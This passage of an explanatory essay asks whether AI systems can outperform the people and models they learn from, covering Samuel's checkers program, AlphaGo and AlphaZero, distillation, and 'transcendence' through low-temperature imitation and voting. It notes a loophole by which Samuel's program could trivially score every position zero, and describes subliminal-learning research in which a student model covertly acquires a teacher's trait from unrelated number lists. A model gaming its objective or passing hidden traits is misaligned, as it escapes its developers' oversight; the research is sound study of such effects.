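Like the machines Wiener described, the program scored positions by adding up weighted terms. Samuel supplied 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not set the weights, or even specify whether each term should count for or against a position. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. After each move, Alpha compared its immediate score for the position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the immediate score closer to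 the look-ahead score. Beta's weights stayed fixed until Alpha won a game, when Beta received Alpha's weights. The program also replaced terms that contributed little with terms from the 22 in reserve.

This method has a loophole, because a program that only tries to make two of its own scores agree can succeed by scoring every position zero. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight of the term for being ahead in pieces, which always gave the program some basis for preferring winning positions. He called this a "sense of direction", and supplying it took very little knowledge of checkers.

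Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play the program could play better than he could. In 1962 it won a well-publicised game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, but lost their rematch. In 1966 it played two contenders for the world title and lost all eight games. One likely reason it fell so far short of the best players is its fixed list of terms, a weakness that Wiener had pointed out. Samuel thought it would be better if the program invented its own terms, but wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this.

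### AlphaGo and its successors

Half a century later, neural networks provided a way. Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. DeepMind first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself, and a second network learned to predict the winner from a position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to decide which lines of play to examine.

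In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Several commentators took move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played, for a mistake. AlphaGo's network trained to predict human moves gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play there. If the program had been limited to moves that experts thought sensible, it would never have considered this one, which is the danger Ashby saw in a designer's opinions.

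AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, used no human games at all. It started from random play, with one network that took in the board and gave two outputs: a probability for each move and a prediction of who would win. Before every move the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each followed a promising line to a new position, asked the network to judge it, and used the answer to update the estimates for the moves that led there. Good moves attracted more simulations, so the final share of simulations was a better guide to play than the network's first impression. When the game ended, training changed the network's weights to reduce this penalty:

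loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the actual result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of that result, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a. (There was also a small penalty for large weights.) The first term corrects the network's predictions, using results that come from the rules. The second brings its move probabilities closer to the shares produced by the search. In effect the network learned from a stronger player, which was the same network combined with search. The program also added random noise to the network's probabilities before each search, so that it sometimes tried moves it would otherwise have ignored.

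After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score overstates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler training method. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used the same kind of network and learning method, but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

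DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's purely to imitate human experts. The imitator began far ahead, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, overtook it within about a day. The imitator was still better at predicting human experts' moves, even though it was now the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human openings and came to prefer some variations of its own. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long sequences of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

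AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training. Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned over many years. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so it can hardly have won by brute calculation. This comes close to what Ashby had asked for, although both programs were still far faster than a human opponent would have been.

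AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and a score that ranked winning above losing. They chose a search method, a way of adjusting the weights and a kind of network that suits a board of squares. They also provided some 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games, so four hours of training used more computing than most universities could have afforded. The designers did not need to know how to beat Stockfish to do any of this, and even world champions could not have told them what the network's weights should be.

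They also had an advantage that few designers have, because a computer can cheaply play millions of games of chess and tell with certainty who won each one. Proof checkers and software tests can similarly check a language model's proofs and code. But a program for treating patients can't test a treatment by playing against itself. It has to wait for patients to get better or worse, or learn from what doctors have written about past patients.

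## Who the teacher is when a model learns from human data

A language model that learns medicine from doctors' writing has many thousands of teachers, nearly all of whom were writing for other people. At some stages of its training, it is hard to say that anyone is teaching it.

### Four kinds of training

Developers use up to four kinds of training on the same model. If no student could outdo its teacher, each kind would impose a different limit.

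| Training | Teacher | What passes to the model | Limit that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Everyone who wrote the text | Which words tend to follow which | It knows no more than the authors |
| Imitation of demonstrations | People who perform the task | What they did in each situation | It performs no better than they do |
| Ratings | People who compare answers | Which answer they preferred | Its answers are no better than raters can recognise |
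| Reward from tests | Nobody, unless a test counts as a teacher | Whether an attempt passed | It learns nothing that the test cannot detect |

In pretraining, a model learns to predict words. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed this stage with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that a model learns some representation of the process that produced the text. He thought that the later work with human teachers was "not teaching it new knowledge" and only conveyed how they wanted the model to behave. This was a reasonable description in early 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve models at mathematics and programming.

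In learning from demonstrations, people write sample answers or steer a robot through a task, and the model is trained to copy them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that an imitator is not in general meant to outperform the expert. They avoid the words "teacher" and "student", which researchers associate with distillation, where a model trains on another model's outputs. If a driver turns right at a crossroads, an imitator learns only which way the driver turned. In distillation, the student can also learn from the teacher network's probabilities, say 80 percent for right and 20 percent for left, which a human driver could not report accurately even if asked.

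When a model learns from ratings, people compare answers, and developers train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer. That network then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that most of the data for this kind of training already came from AI, so the raters never see most of the answers the model learns from. They also don't need to be able to write a good answer. Many people can recognize a funny joke they could not have written, so even if the classroom picture were right, a model trained on ratings could do better than its raters.

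### Where the classroom picture fails

The engineers come closest to being a model's creators, but they do not need to know what it learns. A team with no doctors can train a model that answers medical questions well. The transfer premise (that creators can pass on only what they know) is therefore false if it is about the engineers. A defender would probably apply the premise to the people who wrote the training text instead, since somebody must have known the medicine.

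The people who wrote the training text did not write it to teach the model. They left out whatever their readers already knew, and nobody checked whether the model had understood one page before it went on to the next. But their writing also contains a good deal that they never set out to convey. Sutskever described an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, although no reviewer was trying to teach anyone to recognise a favourable review and nobody had labelled the reviews for the network.

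A model is also trained on far more text than any person could read. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Sutskever told Huang that people hear a billion words in a lifetime. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 11,000 lifetimes to hear. The training data therefore contains some combinations of facts that no single author knows, so a model, like the child with three coaches, can learn more than any one of its teachers knows.

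The student may also have abilities its teachers lack. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were consistently worse at guessing the next token of ordinary web text than even small models such as GPT-2-large. This advantage is narrow. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

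A human pupil has to understand a lesson to benefit much from it. Training a model skips this step because an algorithm adjusts the model's weights directly, without any explanation. So a model can pick up traits from data that do not mention them.

### Traits that pass without a mention

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. Then they fine-tune (further train) a student model on the numbers alone. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" much more often than before.

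Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student started as the same model, and they gave a mathematical reason. In simplified form, let Δ (delta) be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. The student still has the original weights. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training penalises the square of this difference, one small step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η (eta) is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, we multiply this change by Δ:

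Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so to a first approximation the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the prompts are about. The proof requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights, because the same change could have quite a different effect in another network.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. After training, the figure was 50 percent with a medium-sized addition and 10 percent with a very large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they changed the opening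 instructions between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is typically absent when training can change every weight freely.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did produce it that way in a small model. They also found that a common start helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19 percent of students exceeded everyone in the comparison group, and the typical rise was less than one point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning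 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is easier when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

The signal can be crude. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36 percent in another.

These experiments show that a student model can acquire something from its teacher that the teacher's words don't express. A person, by contrast, would not become fonder of cats by copying out a cat lover's lists of numbers. The experiments don't show a student outdoing its teacher, because the teacher has the trait in all of them.

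### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model in pretraining has to predict text, which can be harder than writing it. He therefore rejected the picture of pretraining as a student copying a teacher, which suggests that a perfect copy would be exactly as able as the original.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second even if each has 300 digits. To predict the primes from the product, a reader has to factor it, and no published method can factor a number that large with ordinary computers. Yudkowsky did not expect any of OpenAI's GPT models to manage this. He used the example to argue that predicting a text may require abilities that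 writing it did not.

Less artificial text can be just as hard to predict. Scientists learn their results by doing the experiment, but a model that predicts a paper's results section has only the earlier sections to go on. People may also spend days polishing a passage that the model has to predict right away. Even human mistakes may take skill to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a man so well that she makes his mistakes, which doesn't mean she is as error-prone as he is.

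Yudkowsky went on to call it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several readers thought this was a mistake, even if they accepted his conclusion. A task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. It is easy to predict text slightly better than chance and impossible to predict it perfectly, but people aren't perfect at being human either. In reply, he affirmed a more modest reading of his claim, that prediction, like chess, leaves room for improvement well beyond human ability.

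The modest version is correct, but it does not show how far training will go. Suppose one word in a million depends on a problem no human could solve, and a model now gives the right word a probability of one in a hundred. Solving the problem would remove a penalty of 4.6 on that word but lower the average penalty by less than 0.000005. Training favours the solution only very weakly, and a network may find thousands of easier improvements first. How a model was trained is also different from what it became. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors in a similar sense, since on one level the brain predicts its next sensory input.

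Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name reliably, a model would have to work out who did it from the clues. The novelist may never have done this, because she could choose the murderer first and then invent clues to fit.

When Patel asked whether prediction could only match human performance, Sutskever suggested asking a good enough model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if nobody like that exists. Patel asked where the insight would come from, and Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people. This argument is less convincing than the one about the detective novel. A novelist can describe a brilliant physicist without being able to write her papers, and a model might likewise reproduce how a genius sounds without being able to do the thinking.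 In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he was more critical of the models and said that they generalise "dramatically worse than people".

### Learning to infer what the source already knew

Finzi and colleagues based two experiments on the idea behind the detective novel. They point out that a novelist or a program can start from a hidden cause and produce the evidence, while a predictor has to infer the cause from the evidence.

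In one experiment they took random rows of 32 cells and applied rule 30 four times. (Their models had failed on this rule when it was applied 48 times.) A language model was given the starting row with some of its cells missing and had to predict the final row, one cell at a time. With three cells missing, there are eight possible starting rows. Each new cell of the final row lets the model, in principle, rule out the candidates that do not fit. It takes three bits to identify one row out of eight, so even an ideal predictor incurs a total penalty of about three bits. The models' penalty did fall to about this minimum, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, as we would expect if they were in effect checking every candidate. The program that made the data only has to apply the rule and delete a few cells, without checking any candidates.

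The other experiment used Markov chains, random sequences in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. There were eight symbols, so a chain could be described by a table with eight rows, each giving the chances for the next symbol after a particular one. For each sequence, a program drew a new random table and used it to produce 512 symbols. The model received the table with some rows hidden, followed by the sequence. When the current symbol's row was visible, the model could look up the chances as the program did. Otherwise it had to estimate them from the sequence so far. For example, if B had followed A six times out of eight, B was probably a good guess after the next A.

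The models first learned to look up the visible rows and later learned to estimate the hidden ones. Their final penalty matched what the two methods together should achieve. The program has no estimation step, so the models had learned a skill their source did not have. The data also had more epiplexity (learnable structure) when only some rows were hidden than when all or none were.

The models needed this skill only because they lacked information that the program had. An estimate from a few dozen symbols is worse than the true table, so the program would still be the better predictor of its own sequences. Estimating becomes valuable when nobody has the table. Doctors' notes on a patient record symptoms that a disease produced, sometimes before anyone knew which disease it was. A model that learned to infer the disease from the symptoms could be useful to the doctors who wrote the notes.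 (The researchers could easily have counted the symbols themselves, so the experiment does not show a model outdoing its creators.)

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether a model can recover part of a rule that its training never covers. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models, and Gray used tiny ones with two layers. In the main test, a cell turns on if an odd number of cells are on, counting itself and its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray never corrected the model's answers for one chosen pattern.

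The model could not get the missing answer by analogy, because changing any one of the three cells reverses the result, so the most similar patterns all have the opposite answer. However, the model had to predict four steps in a row, starting each step from its own previous prediction. A wrong answer for the missing pattern therefore caused later errors in places where training did correct them. A separate calculation showed that two steps of data always determine the missing answer and one step never does.

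After short training, only 8 of 80 models found the missing answer. Gray trained models for longer on the patterns where models had failed at first, and 47 of 60 succeeded. When the rule depended on five cells and 8 of its 32 patterns were missing, all ten models succeeded. None of ten succeeded when they had to predict only one step.

Gray designed this training to carry errors forward, which makes it different from ordinary pretraining. A second test used ordinary word-by-word prediction. The model learned to identify pairs of operations on whole numbers, but its training data left out one of the 49 possible pairs. For the four missing pairs that Gray examined most closely, the model was right between 28 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 18 percent for methods that rely on similarity.

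The models learned the missing part of the rule, which the training data implied but no example stated. This result refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between training examples. Gray cautions that it does not show how often large language models do anything similar when they learn from human text.

### The case for a human ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue against relying on human data. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they argue that on its own it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. They say that developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. They also argue that existing human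 data cannot contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people understand.

This last argument does not settle the question for theorems, since a theorem may follow from published mathematics even if nobody has noticed. It is much stronger for discoveries about the world. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's physics. People replaced these ideas by making new observations, which a model that only reads cannot do.

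They use the phrase "impenetrable ceiling" more specifically, for the limit on a model that people reward for how good its actions look in advance. If an expert judges a cake recipe without baking it, the model cannot learn that a strange-looking recipe tastes wonderful. It can learn this if people eat the cake and report what they think. Both kinds of feedback come from people, so the limit comes from rewarding the model before anyone tries the cake, rather than from human involvement itself.

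Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as evidence. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Developers now train their leading models with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so we cannot tell from the mathematical results of late 2026 what text alone would have achieved. Those results therefore do not refute Silver and Sutton.

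In early distillation experiments in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human judges rated the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had barely improved on tests of tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style more than its ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included reasoning written out by its R1 model, and their scores in mathematics rose sharply. The 2023 models probably did poorly more because of what they copied and how weak they were to begin with than because of a general limit on imitation.

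Imitation has a more basic problem when nobody can demonstrate the task. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) had people remotely control robots in three awkward tasks: moving a plate of eight loose tomatoes, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. The operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts, so the robots had almost no successful demonstrations to copy. But the operators could immediately say what had gone wrong, for example that the plate had tilted too far.

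The researchers had an AI coding agent write rules that blocked or softened commands likely to cause such failures, and revise them after watching recordings of the attempts. In one round, the gripper got the marker upright but knocked it over while letting go in nine out of ten attempts, so the agent added a slow, controlled release. With the final rules, operators succeeded in 70 to 90 percent of attempts. Robots trained on the recordings then succeeded in 60 to 70 percent, with the rules still in force. They did far better than the operators had without the rules, but no better than the operators had with them. Training the robots on the failed attempts as well as the successful ones improved their results.

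## Learning from many imperfect teachers

The robots that learned to pour wine did no better than the demonstrations they copied, but a model that only imitates can sometimes outperform every person it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence*, worked out when it can happen and produced it in chess.

### Why a perfect copy falls short

Suppose that k experts produce the training data. For each question, one of them, picked at random, gives an answer, and a reward measures how good the answer is. In chess, the question is a position, the answer is a move, and the reward could be the chance of winning after that move. Let R be the average reward over all the questions in a test. A model achieves transcendence if:

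R(model) > max R(expert i)

In words, the model has to score higher than the best single expert.

The first result in the paper is negative. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest possible training penalty gives each answer exactly the probability that a randomly picked expert would give it. If we sample from this model without changing the probabilities, its score is the experts' average:

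R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ max R(expert i)

If three coaches find the right move 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time, a student who copies each of them equally often will find it 40 percent of the time. The old argument for a limit sets it too high for this kind of student, who matches the best teacher only if all the teachers are equally good.

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Real authors write mostly about certain subjects, and this difference matters a good deal.

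### Taking the likeliest answer

The same copy scores better if we sample from it at a low temperature, which favours its most likely answers. Suppose the father finds the right move 40 percent of the time and plays each of six wrong moves 10 percent of the time. A faithful copy also scores 40 percent. At a temperature of 0.5 the copy plays the right move about 73 percent of the time, at 0.25 about 98 percent, and always taking the most likely move raises this to 100 percent.

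The copy has no information about this position beyond what was in the father's games. It plays better because it follows his preferences without his lapses, so the capability premise (that equal knowledge means equal capability) fails here.

Whether it helps to always take the likeliest move depends on how the father's mistakes are distributed. Suppose he finds the right move 40 percent of the time but makes the same tempting mistake half the time. A faithful copy also scores 40 percent, but a copy that always takes the likeliest move makes that mistake every time and scores zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, sampling at a low enough temperature achieves transcendence if and only if always taking the likeliest answer would beat the best expert.

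When a student learns from several experts, taking its likeliest answer amounts to a vote among them. Suppose two coaches each find the right move 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, the first always plays the same bad knight move and the second always pushes the wrong pawn. A low-temperature copy of either coach alone would always be wrong. A copy of both plays the right move 40 percent of the time, the knight move 30 percent and the pawn move 30 percent, so at a low temperature it is always right. Henrich's learners improved by picking the best person to copy, whereas this student copies everyone without learning who is best.

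*Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) offers a related explanation for students that beat their teachers in another kind of model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. The students need far fewer steps, and they may also favor the most likely outputs more than their teachers do.

### How much a vote can add

The Marquis de Condorcet studied the mathematics of such votes in the eighteenth century. If one person is right about a yes-or-no question 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 such people is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this works when each voter does better than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. When a question has many possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any other, so a group can choose it even if each member is usually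 wrong.

The condition about correlation is the harder one to meet. If γ (gamma) is the correlation between any two voters, then n voters are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between voters, 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, whose majority would be right just 73 percent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even a thousand voters would be equivalent to no more than about ten.

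The same paper proves that a majority vote can still be reliable when votes are correlated. Sometimes a shared cause, such as a trap that fools most chess players, makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. In a very large electorate, the majority is wrong exactly as often as such a cause occurs. If none ever occurs, a large enough electorate still reaches the right answer, though it needs more voters than it would if votes were independent.

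### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on about a billion human chess games played on Lichess in 2023. They trained three models, one only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the others with limits of 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and received the games as plain text, without the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish. It lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

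At ordinary temperatures the models did not surpass their sources, as the theorem predicts. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays the move it considers most likely, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper reports a rating nearer 1450 for the 1000 model. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93 points in 100 games against a player rated 1000.

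Most of this gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that they don't all blunder in the same positions.

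The 1500 model did not improve on its sources, which Zhang and colleagues think is because of a lack of diversity. In positions that came up often, stronger players' moves varied less. A 1000-rated player may play much like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not mostly random mistakes, presumably because 1500-rated players tend to lack the same knowledge.

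This is plausible, but the chess experiment did not vary diversity while holding the ratings fixed. The researchers did this in an artificial sorting task with five simulated experts, where the model beat the experts when they differed enough from one another and the temperature was low. In chess, the researchers could measure diversity only in positions with many recorded games, which left out most of the middle game.

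All three models ended up near 1500, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size cannot play blindfold chess any better. Later work makes this less likely. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took copies of the same three models, and of a fourth of the same size that had learned from players of all ratings, and trained them further on grandmasters' games. The copies of the fourth model played markedly better than the copies of the other three.

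Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it does not show transcendence, because they did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

### Beating specialists

Natalie Abreu and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which an imitator can beat all its sources:

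- Skill denoising: the sources write about the same things but make different mistakes, and the mistakes cancel out.
- Skill selection: the sources know different things, and each writes mostly about what it knows.
- Skill generalization: no source has the answer, but it follows from what several of them know between them.

The chess models improved by denoising. To study all three kinds of improvement, Abreu and colleagues built an imaginary world. They took a network of facts about people, places and occupations from the public database Wikidata and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They then simulated experts who each believed some true facts and some false ones, and had them write paragraphs of simple sentences. After training on these paragraphs, a model had to complete sentences about the true facts.

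In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on data from 100 such experts got over 80 percent of the facts right when it always chose the most likely answer. On a typical fact, about 20 experts are right, but the other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the correct answer is still the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model did little better than a single expert.

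That would not work if most of the 80 shared a misconception. The model can still get the answer right if the people who know better write most of the text on the subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer's scores are the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. If both write equally often about both subjects, a faithful copy of their combined work also scores 60 percent. But if nine tenths of the writing on each subject comes from its expert, the copy scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30, or 84 percent, even without a low temperature.

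For a faithful copy of two experts, a and b, to beat them both, this average over the test questions must be positive:

average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, and g is the share of that question's training text that the expert wrote. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the lawyer wrote mostly about cryptography and the cryptographer mostly about law, the average would be negative, and the copy would do worse than either expert.

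In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 fields and let each expert know as little as 1 percent of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, but it fell when the experts wrote more about fields they did not know. Pretraining text on subjects such as tax law probably comes mostly from people who know the subject, because few outsiders write about it. This is probably less true of subjects such as dieting.

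### Selection in chess and in language models

Frisoni and colleagues tested selection in chess. They trained ten small models, each on one grandmaster's games, and combined the best five using a router, a small network that selects which two to rely on at each point. Counting a draw as half a win, the combined model scored about 69 percent against Stockfish's weakest setting, compared with 66 percent for the best single imitator. It also did better than versions whose parts were trained on random shares of the same games, so specialisation seems to have mattered. But it did not outperform the grandmasters themselves, who would hardly ever lose to Stockfish at that setting.

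Developers of large language models now do something similar on purpose. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Xiaomi first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. A student model then wrote its own answers, and the specialist in the relevant field scored each token by how likely the specialist would have been to write it.

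The finished student scored higher than the best teacher on 8 of 12 tests and lower on 4. Most of the differences were under one point, but the student was 6.3 points behind on a web search test. No single teacher was best at everything, so a student could beat each of them overall just by staying close to the best one in every field.

By default the developers also rewarded correct results, so this was not pure imitation, though that reward may not be essential. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports an earlier finding about text specialists that had all started from the same model. After careful tuning, a student trained on a fixed set of the specialists' answers did as well as one whose own answers the specialists scored. According to *P²-MOPD* (2026), DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the developers of Kimi have also used the scoring method. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes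 a model that learned from twelve specialists.

A student that learns by selection need not surpass any specialist in that specialist's own field. In *HuluOPD*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on the judgements of five others, each a specialist in one kind of medical image, such as ultrasound or dental X-rays. With a tenth of the specialists' combined parameters, the student kept 94 percent of their score on questions. It was somewhat worse than each specialist at that specialist's own work, but it would presumably still beat any one specialist on a test that mixed all five kinds of image.

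### Putting two people's facts together

Suppose one author mentions that Ada's mother is Mia, and another that Mia was born in Oslo. Neither knows where Ada's mother was born, but anyone who reads both can work it out, which is an example of skill generalization.

Combining facts from different experts is surprisingly hard for models. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and 80,000 two-step questions, each of which one expert could answer alone. The model learned nearly all the single facts. On questions that needed facts from two different experts, it was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a method that guesses from which names and relations tend to occur together. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37 percent.

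Accuracy rose to over 60 percent when the model wrote down the linking name first. Writing "Mia" splits the hard question into two easy ones, and at least one expert knows the answer to each.

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that larger models have the same difficulty when they must answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. Every model answered single-step questions correctly at least 99 percent of the time. When the models had to identify another person first, only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent, and most of the others scored close to chance. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

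In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a standard network on two-step questions whose linking name had never appeared in a two-step example. It answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed networks that run twice and pass the linking name from the first run to the second. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the new design improved for a while and then got worse, though it could still recall both facts.

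These results apply to answers that a model gives without writing out its reasoning first. Writing it out lets a model work one step at a time. Eight billion parameters is also small compared with MiMo's 309 billion, so the largest models may well do better.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the voters make, and language models make strikingly similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. (Errors in the answer key could explain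 some of this, since good models would then agree on an answer marked wrong.)

A vote among such models can add almost nothing to the judgment of a single model. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three language models from different companies predicted share prices, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By the formula above, they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 64.9 percent for three independent models of the same accuracy.

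Voting can even lose knowledge that some of the voters have. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same plausible wrong answer. Someone who knew which model to trust on each question could have done far better than the vote.

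Choosing well among the answers also has a limit. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. Any method that picks one of the models' answers must also fail on those 17, so it can score at most about 95 percent.

A model trained on human writing has the same two problems. If nearly everyone who writes about a disease is wrong about its cause, choosing the most likely answer will only make the model repeat the error more consistently. If nobody has the right idea, the model has no correct answer to select.

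Generalization can go further, because the right idea may follow from facts that different people recorded, but somebody has to have recorded them.

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which means acquiring skills that none of the sources has. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

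Low temperature may even hinder discovery. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Suppose it gave the most likely move in that position a probability of one half, making that move 5,000 times as likely as move 37. At a temperature of 0.5, it would be 25 million times as likely, and a pure imitator would practically never play move 37. At a high temperature, the imitator would occasionally play move 37, along with other moves that people rarely make, but it could not identify move 37 as a good one.

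## A stronger student under a weaker teacher

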